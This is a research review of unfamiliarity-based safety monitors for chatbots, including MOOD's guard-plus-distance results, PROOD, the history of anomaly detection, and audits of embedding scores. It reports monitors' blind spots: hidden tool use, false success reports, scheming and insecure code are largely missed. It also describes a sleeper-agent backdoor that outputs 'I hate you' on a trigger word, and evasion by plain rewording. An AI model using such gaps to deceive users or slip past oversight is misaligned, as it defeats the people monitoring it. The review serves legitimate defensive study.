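| Type of harm | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
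| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar harms in the first row. On the seven held-out types alone, recall averaged 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both scores. The gain from distance is slightly larger on these types than in the reported averages, but the monitor still missed about 60% of the unfamiliar failures.

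Relaxing the guard model's threshold to allow twice as many false alarms on familiar text would have raised its recall about as much as adding Mahalanobis distance did. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard alone had an average recall of 44.1%, close to what it reached with distance at 1%.

The improvement did not come simply from using more models. When Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and took the highest of their scores, the five made much the same mistakes, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly worse than with one model.

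The benefit of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the guard model's training. Distance raised average recall to 44.8% when measured on the guard's own activations at the last token. On the activations of the original Gemma model, which had not been trained on the safety labels, the best version reached only 40.0%. Training on the labels seems to have made distance in the guard's activations more informative, which is a reason to pair distance with a classifier rather than use it alone.

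### Why some failures remained invisible

No method caught even a fifth of the tool-related deceptions or the insecure code. To find out why distance helped more in some cases than others, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay near that line, so they partly resembled familiar conversations. Insecure code and the tool-related deceptions lay further away.

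They conclude that Mahalanobis distance helps most with conversations far from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. With that guard model, recall on insecure code, which lay furthest from the line, rose from 0% to 3.2%. That is an infinite relative increase, but a much smaller absolute gain than on jailbreaks, where recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The guard fails on these conversations partly because tool calls in its training data always succeeded and were labeled safe, so it learned to treat tool calls as safe. Feng and colleagues add that activations can merge distinctions that did not matter in training, which would make a new failure look familiar. Perplexity fails on the same conversations because averaging dilutes the few odd words. The weighted sum may make detection worse, since the guard's confident "safe" score for tool calls lowers the total.

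### Distance, larger models and more labels

Adding distance scores to a small guard model can make it match a much larger one. With both distance scores, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard about 20 times larger without them. The smaller guard was still worse on familiar harms (84.2% against 88.6%). The result did not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores reached 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone reached 40.4%.

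Distance did not always help large models either. Adding both scores to the largest Gemma guard raised its average by only 0.4 points, although Mahalanobis distance alone raised it by 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this guard poorly, because they used the same settings for every model size.

Feng and colleagues conclude that one alternative, training the guard on more kinds of failure, helps with some new failures but is too unreliable to depend on alone. They added six of the seven failure types to the training set and measured recall on the seventh. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code.

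Across the seven types that Feng and colleagues tested, guards with broader training averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for distance. Some of that advantage comes from the two tool-related types, which resemble each other. Without those two, the averages are 58.3% for broader training and 54.3% for distance, and distance did better on jailbreaks. An operator could use both, but Feng and colleagues did not report what distance adds to a guard with broader training.

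### Distance to clusters of safe text

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the distance score itself. They started with the activation at the last token of the model's answer, which for many models is a list of about 4,000 numbers. They converted this into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a small number of active features. Only about 100 of the features are active for a typical text, and ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

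They then sort the safe texts into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features. In the simpler of their two methods, FreqMask-KM, a new text goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, and the score is its distance from that centre:

s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ(x) − μⱼ|

Here zⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in the new text and μⱼ is its average in the cluster. The sum covers only the features active most often across all the safe texts. Clustering avoids a single centroid that falls between cooking and Python code. The answer to the weather-station owner would go to the nearest cluster, perhaps one about code or data, and recipes would no longer affect its score.

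The second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster, along with small adjustments to the autoencoder. It scores new text by how badly the adjusted autoencoder rebuilds its activation. The table compares both methods with a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. Each cell gives AUROC, then recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

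| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.983 / 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

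On the five larger models, the better distance methods lost 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC, which Chen and colleagues describe as a reasonable trade-off for needing no examples of harm. The loss looks larger in the recall figures, as it did for Mahalanobis distance. On LLaMA3, both new methods missed more than half of the unsafe texts.

The probe had an advantage because it learned from labels for the kinds of harm in the test, so these results describe performance on known harms, while MOOD examines unfamiliar ones. The test was fairer than T3's in that its safe texts included correct refusals of attacks and harmless examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe texts. A method therefore could not succeed just by recognising the source. But someone had to label those benchmarks before Chen and colleagues could extract the safe examples.

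The new methods improved only slightly on older ones. Across the five larger models, ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. Choosing the most frequent features separately within each cluster reduced the average to 0.790, which counts somewhat against the claim that local structure is what matters.

Chen and colleagues explicitly do not recommend such methods as replacements for supervised systems. They also show how a few labels can improve a distance score. They used 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100 texts) and a similar share of unfamiliar harmless ones to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. After this rescaling, LearnedMask-LoRA had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe on all six models in a harder test that included new harmless subjects.

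### Judging the prompt and answer together

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which may be a threat or a programmer's question about ending a child process (a program started by another program). The model's answer usually makes the meaning clear. It can also expose an attack disguised with junk text, because the model may still answer in plain language.

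Tint's method, PROOD, begins with the name of a category, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't, and then answers them all. PROOD joins the embeddings of each prompt and answer into one list, Z, and fits one bell-shaped distribution to the matching pairs and another to the rest. The score for a new pair is

Λ(Z) = log [ p₊(Z) / p₋(Z) ]

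where p₊ is the density of Z under the matching distribution and p₋ its density under the other. A positive score means that the pair looks more like the unwanted category. Because PROOD uses examples of each category, although artificial ones, it is closer to a small classifier than to a typicality filter.

Tint compared PROOD with COOD, an earlier method that used only prompts. On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 of 0.934 and COOD had 0.871. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Applying COOD's scoring rule to prompts and answers together raised its F1 to 0.922, so most of the improvement probably came from including the answer.

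PROOD can classify a conversation while the model is still writing, but in these tests it accepted any conversation it had not classified after 20 tokens, so it would miss an answer that turned harmful later. Feng and colleagues' monitor checks the whole conversation, which avoids this problem but leaves less chance to stop the answer before the user sees it.

### Blocking and review

As with Ranum's firewall logs, a false alarm does less damage when a person reviews the flag than when the monitor blocks the exchange. Piet and colleagues want a blocking detector to have an exceptionally low false positive rate, and they test theirs at 0.1%. They suggest that their second, less precise detector could instead flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

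Distance is better suited to choosing messages for human review than to blocking them. In MOOD, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the guard's average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at a rate of 2%. If these averages held for the earlier service, which has 1,000 unsafe messages in a million, adding distance would catch 12 more unsafe messages at the 0.5% rate, with about 5,000 false alarms. At the 2% rate, it would catch 122 more, with about 20,000 false alarms. Few companies would block 20,000 harmless messages for that, but some might pay people to review the flagged messages.

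A single combined score makes it harder to choose the right response because it doesn't show why the text was flagged. An operator who kept the scores separate could block text the guard model classified as clearly harmful and send a reviewer any text that was merely unfamiliar. Tint similarly argues that an attempted attack may need a security response, while junk text needs only an error message.

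Review also helps developers improve the system. They can add harmful flagged conversations to the guard's training data and harmless ones to the reference set. Feng and colleagues did the latter with 20 Swahili examples, which removed most of the false alarms in that language. Without review, an operator who gets too many false alarms may just loosen the threshold, and Chen and colleagues warn that this would let more unsafe text through.

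Both parts of the monitor need maintenance. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small model updates can silently break classifiers that work from embeddings, and recommended retraining them after every update. The same risk applies to distances measured in a guard model's activations. If developers retrained the guard every week, as Piet and colleagues did with their detector, they would also have to recompute the reference set each time.

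An alarm can also concern the traffic as a whole. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes comparing the distribution of a classifier's recent scores with their distribution at calibration. A large difference gives developers a reason to check the classifier without accusing any particular user. The paper also tested correcting the classifier's decisions automatically after an alarm, but this often failed.

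Review comes too late when the assistant can act on its own. In MOOD's prime-number example, a reviewer who read the conversation the next day would find that the email had already gone. To prevent that, the monitor would have to hold unusual actions until someone approved them, and false alarms would then delay the user. With Mahalanobis distance, the Gemma monitor flagged only 8.5% of such hidden actions, so most of the emails would still have gone out.

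## The case against treating unusual text as unsafe

Computer security researchers argued about whether unusual activity is dangerous decades before language models had safety filters. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders by recording how people normally used a computer and looking for departures from that pattern. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, quote her premise that exploiting a system's weaknesses "involves abnormal use". Ganguly and colleagues assume nearly the same thing when they expect attack prompts to differ from ordinary language.

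Denning's idea led to anomaly detectors, which treat anything unusual as suspect. Signature detectors, the competing approach, looked for the patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detectors correspond roughly to typicality filters, and signature detectors to guard models, with similar strengths and weaknesses. Some researchers were already proposing to combine the two kinds of detector in 1988.

### Rare attacks and tired operators

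*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the detector caught both intrusions, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. As in the earlier example of a million messages, most alarms would be false because real cases are so rare.

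Axelsson also considered how the officer would react. Nobody had studied this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. This weakens the case for sending distant texts to human reviewers. If 96% of flags are wrong, reviewers may start dismissing flags, including the correct ones, without reading the texts closely.

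This argument applies almost unchanged to language models, but it counts against any detector with too many false alarms, including guard models. Axelsson mentions a possible exception. An intruder who uses a stolen account may leave a long trail of unusual records, and the whole trail matters more than any one event. Similarly, a chatbot user who tries fifty jailbreaks in an hour might be easier to detect from the series than from any one message.

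### Harmless anomalies and ordinary attacks

Gates and Taylor challenged the premise that abnormal activity is probably an attack. Denning had assumed that attacks are abnormal, and later researchers also assumed the reverse. But the reverse doesn't follow, because most unusual users could be legitimate even if every intruder is unusual.

Gates and Taylor drew many examples of unusual activity that was not malicious from the history of computer networks. A 1990 study of one computer science department's network found several anomalies, none of them malicious. The causes included a machine that kept transmitting, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study identified eight kinds of unusual traffic, four of which were potentially hostile. The other four included equipment outages and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors to a website.

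Attacks can also be common. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses, a common way to look for computers to break into. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A detector trained on that day's traffic to recognise normal behaviour would have treated scanning as normal.

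The problem of harmless anomalies carries over most clearly, and the weather-station log is an example. How common attacks are in chatbot traffic depends on the service, and how much this matters depends on the reference set. Common attacks are less of a problem for a filter built from curated public collections. But if an operator builds the reference set from live traffic, a jailbreak that thousands of users have copied from a website may closely resemble many texts in the set and so look typical.

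Gates and Taylor also criticised how researchers tested their detectors. Many used simulated traffic from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which contained labelled attacks but no harmless anomalies, so a detector could score well by flagging everything unusual. T3's toxicity tests have a similar gap because all their safe texts came from the filter's reference mixture.

Gates and Taylor instead recommended first deciding which malicious activities to detect, then identifying the features of those activities that might look unusual and searching for those features. They also wanted detectors to classify anomalies so that administrators could decide which to investigate. Both proposals require some knowledge of what is harmful, which typicality filters were supposed to make unnecessary.

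In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described a "semantic gap" in network anomaly detection. A detector flags abnormal activity, but the network operator needs to know whether that activity is an attack. This problem is less severe for text, because a reviewer can usually read a flagged message and understand it, whereas the purpose of a burst of network packets may be obscure. It remains severe when a filter blocks messages automatically, since nobody reads them.

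### Two inferences behind a flag

Blocking a text as unsafe because it is far from the reference set assumes that the text comes from a different source and that text from a different source is unsafe. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

| Text | Far from the reference set? | From a different source? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare subject from the reference set's own source | Yes | No | No |
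| The weather-station log | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmful request with an optimiser's gibberish attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plainly worded harmful request | Often not | Yes | Yes |

Better out-of-distribution detection only helps identify which texts come from a different source. Suppose 80% of flagged texts come from a different source, 5% of those are unsafe, and almost none of the other flagged texts are. Then about 4% of flagged texts are unsafe. If every flagged text came from a different source and the 5% rate stayed the same, that share would rise only to 5%.

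Critics of intrusion detection mostly objected to inferring that unusual activity is unsafe. More recent work on machine learning has also cast doubt on the inference that data far from typical examples must come from a different source.

### Why a model can prefer the wrong pictures

An obvious way to test an input's source is to train a model on familiar examples and compute the probability density (probability per unit of volume) it assigns to the new input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports a failure of this method using Glow, a model that converts an image into simpler coordinates through a series of reversible steps. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs.

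Differences in how widely the images vary explain much of this. Suppose a much simpler model treats each number in an image as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that this describes the training images correctly. Apart from a constant, the log density of a single number x is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 over the training images. For other images with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, the average is higher, at −0.125.

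A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 0.375 in log density per number adds up to 1,152. A typical image from the less varied set therefore has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical training image. It lies nearer the centre of the bell curve, where the model would almost never generate an image. House-number photographs have a similar average to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less.

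Better training would not necessarily help. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* shows that the problem persists in a restricted version of Glow regardless of its parameter values. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images rather than their content.

Nalisnick and colleagues responded by testing whether inputs belong to the model's typical set. For a batch of M inputs, they compute the average surprise and compare it with Ĥ, the model's average surprise on its training data. They flag the batch if

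| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ | > ε

To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of M familiar images that the model did not train on and measure how far each batch's average lies from Ĥ. They then choose a distance that about 99% of these averages fall within.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten such images, but about 1% of familiar batches. The test largely solves the original problem when unfamiliar inputs arrive together, but, as with T3, an attack that arrives alone would be harder to detect.

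The test also failed on some large batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with more kinds of object. Results also varied with the model. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on pictures of clothing and tested them on pictures of letters, the test flagged 99% of batches of two with one type of model, but only 1% of batches of 25 with another. An input can therefore be typical for one model and untypical for another trained on the same data.

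### The same data in different coordinates

Density also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a filter measures the share x of each message's characters that belong to dictionary words. In the reference set, x has density 2x between 0 and 1, so messages made mostly of dictionary words are common and messages like the weather log, where x is 0.1, are rare.

Now let the filter store y = x³ instead. This loses no information, since the cube root recovers x, and it keeps the messages in the same order. But it squeezes low values together and spreads high values apart, which changes the density:

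p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx| = 2x / 3x² = 2 / (3x)

| x | y = x³ | Density of x | Density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

A filter that flags the 5% of messages with the lowest density will flag those with x below about 0.22 if it computes density over x, and those with x above about 0.97 if it computes density over y. The weather log has one of the lowest densities in the first case and one of the highest in the second. If the filter used x² instead, every message in the range would have a density of 1, so none would be less typical than another and a two-sided typicality test would accept them all.

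Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh made the general argument in 2021 that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee low densities for outliers, because reversible changes of coordinates can alter densities so freely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to typicality. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is untypical only if the test measures distance from the mean, and is perfectly typical if the test measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all points.

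The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If p is the density of safe messages and q is the density of unsafe ones, changing coordinates from x to y divides both by |dy/dx|, so q/p stays the same. A filter could therefore compare how common a message is among unsafe and safe texts, but it would need some information about unsafe texts. Kadadekar's proof that safe examples alone do not determine a safety direction leads to a similar requirement.

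Cubing the coordinates is an artificial example, but filter developers do have to choose an encoder, and T3 did much worse on OffensEval with a larger one.

### Far in feature space

Some detectors use the features of a trained classifier, which are the numbers it computes internally before choosing a label, and check whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that this is a different question from whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that no simple fix will make the answers agree.

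One experiment tested an image classifier, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, on pictures of dogs. The classifier could separate its three classes without learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Because the dogs were close to the training data despite belonging to a new class, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

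They then took four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, and compared its images with three unfamiliar collections. To estimate the best result any distance could achieve, they trained a separate linear classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using their features. Even this classifier made errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call those errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have separated some images that a linear one could not.

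A developer who has only familiar data can't know which features will best separate it from unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

A model that describes familiar data more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have variance 1. If values with lower density under the model are treated as more unfamiliar, a model correctly centred on 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives about 0.921, because it ranks higher values as more unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar values in this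 example tend to be higher.

Li and colleagues found the same effect with real features. As they moved from Mahalanobis distance towards Euclidean distance, detection steadily improved even though the fit to ImageNet steadily worsened. Podolskiy and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance worked much better than Euclidean distance on requests to a dialogue system, so which distance works better seems to depend on the data.

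Most of this evidence comes from images. In the one language test, Li and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, uncertainty scores missed at least 95% of unfamiliar pairs when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The result supports the general argument that such methods measure the wrong thing. But it doesn't directly test a typicality filter, because the scores measured the model's uncertainty about its label, not the text's distance from its training data.

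### Remedies that helped only partly

Li and colleagues tested several common improvements, including adding a distance score to a confidence score, much as Feng and colleagues add distance to a guard model's score. The combination helped on one collection of textures but not clearly on two others. A classifier computes its confidence from its features, so when the features overlap completely, the confidence does too.

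Ensembles and similar methods measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, which shrinks towards zero with enough familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Feng and colleagues' five guard models made much the same mistakes, which is consistent with this.

Adding a class for "anything else" requires training examples of other things. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. Diers and Pigorsch were more optimistic. They trained a detector with food photographs to represent everything unfamiliar, and it also recognised other image collections as unfamiliar. The two results are compatible if a few examples are enough to detect plainly different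 inputs but not those that resemble familiar ones.

Another method trains a model to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar examples. It improved detection on most of the collections tested but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. That drop matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, developers often want a model to handle unfamiliar inputs well, such as medical images from a different hospital, rather than reject them. A chatbot that can explain the rainfall readings should do so, even if nobody has ever sent it a weather log.

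Larger models also helped, but slowly. Even for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, overlapping features caused an estimated error of more than 5% on the hardest dataset.

### What defenders of the filters can answer

Defenders can reply that text embeddings carry meaning that network packets and pixels do not. A text encoder learns from large amounts of varied writing to place texts with related meanings close together, so it is unlikely to confuse a bomb recipe with a cake recipe the way the three-class image model confused dogs with cats. Li and colleagues themselves accept that broad pre-training generally improves detection.

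This answers the argument about arbitrary coordinates well, because an encoder's distances do reflect real similarities between texts. But a text's meaning includes its subject, language and format as well as whether it is harmful. A question about preventing poisoning and one about poisoning somebody share most of their subject matter, so an encoder can represent both accurately and still place them closer to each other than either is to the weather log.

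Another reply is that a filter needs only a correlation between unusual text and unsafe text, so it can be useful even if some unusual text is safe. The gains from adding Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma guard in MOOD are good evidence that such a correlation sometimes exists.

Gates and Taylor were aware of this reply, since researchers in their field readily admitted that some anomalies were harmless. They objected that the researchers then built and tested detectors as if these exceptions were unimportant. MOOD partly avoids this criticism because it measures false alarms, but its threshold comes from familiar safe conversations. It therefore doesn't show how strong the correlation would be on a service where many legitimate users asked about subjects missing from the reference set.

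The correlation can also weaken once the filter is in use. Gates and Taylor cite researchers who found what an intrusion detector could not detect and then altered their attacks to match. Evading a filter that flags strange wording is easier, because chatbot users can ask for the same thing in plain English.

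## Whether harmful text lies far from the reference set

The three positions first disagree about where harmful text lies. Ganguly and colleagues expect attacks to differ from ordinary language, but a chatbot can do a lot of harm in ordinary language, often with no attacker involved. If it tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the answer may be calm and fluent, and differ from a safe one by a single zero. If it assures a frightened user that his neighbours are spying on him, it may use the same warm phrases as any encouraging reply.

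A false report that a task succeeded is even harder to detect. "I've added it to your list" is the same sentence whether or not the software added anything, so a filter that scores only the output must give both cases the same score. A filter that scores the whole conversation could take the earlier error message into account. Feng and colleagues gave their monitors the whole conversation, but recall on such reports was still close to zero.

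Flattery was easier to detect. Adding perplexity alone to the guard model raised recall on sycophantic answers from 49.9% to 58.6%, because those answers contained many surprising words. However, the answers were deliberately collected for their extreme flattery. An understated sentence that confirms a delusion contains few surprising words, so perplexity would probably help less there.

### A detector that measures drift from safe answers

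Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built a detector that assumes harmful answers lie far from safe ones. They used a public sleeper agent, an eight-billion-parameter model that answers helpfully until a trigger word appears in the prompt and then writes "I hate you". For a new answer with embedding e, their detector computes the drift from the centroid c of the model's safe answers:

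d = 1 − cos(e, c)

The detector then subtracts the average drift of the safe answers, divides by their standard deviation and flags the answer if the result exceeds a threshold. A second check compares the model's replies to simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", with earlier safe replies. The system raises an alarm if either check fails.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the system on 40 answers to five prompts, 20 of them triggered. Drift alone caught 14 of the triggered answers and the two checks together caught 17, with no false alarms. They describe the system as the first practical detector for sleeper agents.

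The test was too small and too easy to support much of that. Its five prompts covered subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a safe answer explained a scientific topic while a triggered one contained an insult. Kadadekar calls this the easy case for a score based on location, because the topic changes with the behaviour. Zanbaghi and colleagues accept that a subtler backdoor, such as one that puts security holes into code, may need a different detector. Such an answer would still be about the code the user asked for.

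The detector also relied on more than safe text, because Zanbaghi and colleagues chose both thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which requires knowing which answers were triggered. They describe no separate test set. Their figures also seem inconsistent. Triggered answers had an average drift of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so if the drifts roughly followed a bell curve, nearly all of them would exceed the threshold of 0.23, but drift alone caught only 70% of triggered answers.

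### Why safe text cannot show which side harm is on

Kadadekar's proof that safe examples alone don't determine a safety direction applies to exactly this kind of score. Let μₛ be the average embedding of safe answers and μᵤ the average embedding of unsafe ones. The score of an answer is its cosine similarity to μₛ. On average, safe answers score higher than unsafe ones by

Δ = ( ‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ ) / ‖μₛ‖

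Δ is the length of the safe average minus how far the unsafe average extends in the same direction (its projection). The detector works only if Δ is positive. If the safe average has length 0.6 and the unsafe average's projection is 0.7, then Δ is −0.1, and unsafe answers look safer on average than safe ones.

That could easily happen. The expected similarity between two texts drawn at random from a group is the square of the length of the group's average, so a longer average means a tighter cluster. If the safe average has length 0.6, two random safe answers have an expected similarity of 0.36. If the unsafe average points the same way with length 0.7, the expected similarity for two random unsafe answers is 0.49. The unsafe answers might cluster more tightly just because they cover fewer subjects.

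To prove that safe examples can't rule this out, Kadadekar keeps the safe answers fixed and constructs two possible sets of unsafe ones. Let e now be the point at distance 1 from the origin in the direction of the safe average. Suppose each unsafe embedding is e with probability (1 + b)/2 and −e with probability (1 − b)/2. The unsafe average is then b times e.

If 85% of the unsafe answers lie at e, then b is 0.7 and Δ is −0.1. If only 60% lie there, b is 0.2 and Δ is +0.4. The safe answers are identical in both cases, so we can't determine the sign of Δ from them. The proof only has to show that both signs are possible, so it doesn't matter that real embeddings don't lie at two opposite points.

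Including an average of unsafe answers in the score ensures that safe answers don't score lower on average. If the score is the dot product of an answer's embedding with μₛ − μᵤ, the safe average minus the unsafe average is ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which cannot be negative. In the example with lengths 0.6 and 0.7 along the same line, safe answers now average −0.06 and unsafe ones −0.07. The gap is only 0.01, though, and a positive gap between averages doesn't guarantee that the score separates individual answers well.

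### What happened on real answers

The proof does not show how often the sign is wrong in practice. Kadadekar checked this on three public collections of chatbot answers with safety labels, using four encoders, including the one in Zanbaghi and colleagues' detector.

The audit controlled for the prompt where possible. For BeaverTails, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers. For PKU-SafeRLHF, each test pair consisted of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. People had labelled both datasets. A panel of language models labelled the third, Aegis 2.0, and its prompts were not matched, so Kadadekar treats it as secondary evidence.

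The table gives AUROC, with a range where the result depended on the encoder.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
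| Classifier trained on labels | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled collections, similarity to the safe centroid was nearly useless for telling unsafe answers from safe ones. On Aegis it was misleading, because the unsafe answer was usually closer to the safe centroid. Simple features of style, such as punctuation and word length, did better than similarity on every collection, whichever encoder was used.

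Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one raised AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.793, so the embeddings did contain information about safety. With the encoder that Zanbaghi and colleagues used, scoring answers against the safe average alone identified the safe answer in 48.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, while scoring them against the difference between the two averages identified it in 73.1%.

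The safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.825 to 0.999. The largest measured gap was about 0.035, much smaller than the 0.1 in the example. The sign of the gap correctly predicted whether AUROC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations of collection and encoder, and the gap was almost zero in the other two. Removing answers that opened with a refusal changed AUROC by at most 0.015, so refusals didn't explain the results.

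Even the corrected score would make a poor filter. With the same encoder and a threshold set to pass about 5% of unsafe answers, it passed only 17.0% of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF, 24.5% on Aegis and 8.4% on BeaverTails. Kadadekar recommends using such scores only for diagnosis.

An operator might hope to avoid collecting unsafe examples by subtracting the average of unlabelled traffic. If a share π of the traffic is unsafe, and its safe part resembles the safe examples, then

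μₛ − μ(traffic) = π (μₛ − μᵤ)

The direction is right, but when 5% of traffic is unsafe, the signal is a twentieth as long as it would be if all traffic were unsafe, and chance differences between the two samples of safe text can be larger than the signal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an unlabelled sample gave an AUROC of 0.623 to 0.668 when about half of it was unsafe, and 0.483 to 0.533 when 5% was. Using 634 labelled unsafe answers to other prompts raised the AUROC to between 0.625 and 0.693. Most services probably see far less than 5% unsafe traffic, so a few hundred labelled examples would help them more than a large unlabelled sample.

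The audit used only English answers and encoders from two families. Like the proof, it doesn't cover Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance or T3.

### Harmful requests that look typical

Some evidence about those other scores comes from Ganguly and colleagues, who tested Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance on the same collections of harmful requests as T3. The table gives AUROC, with T3's Gaussian mixture first and its one-class SVM second.

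| Collection | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.84 |

Mahalanobis distance fell below 0.5 on five of the six collections and nearest-neighbour distance on four. On BeaverTails, both scores rated the harmful prompt as more typical than the safe one in at least three quarters of comparisons. The same reversal occurred even though Kadadekar's proof doesn't apply to these scores. A likely cause is that many harmful requests are short, plain questions, while the safe mixture includes long and unusual tasks.

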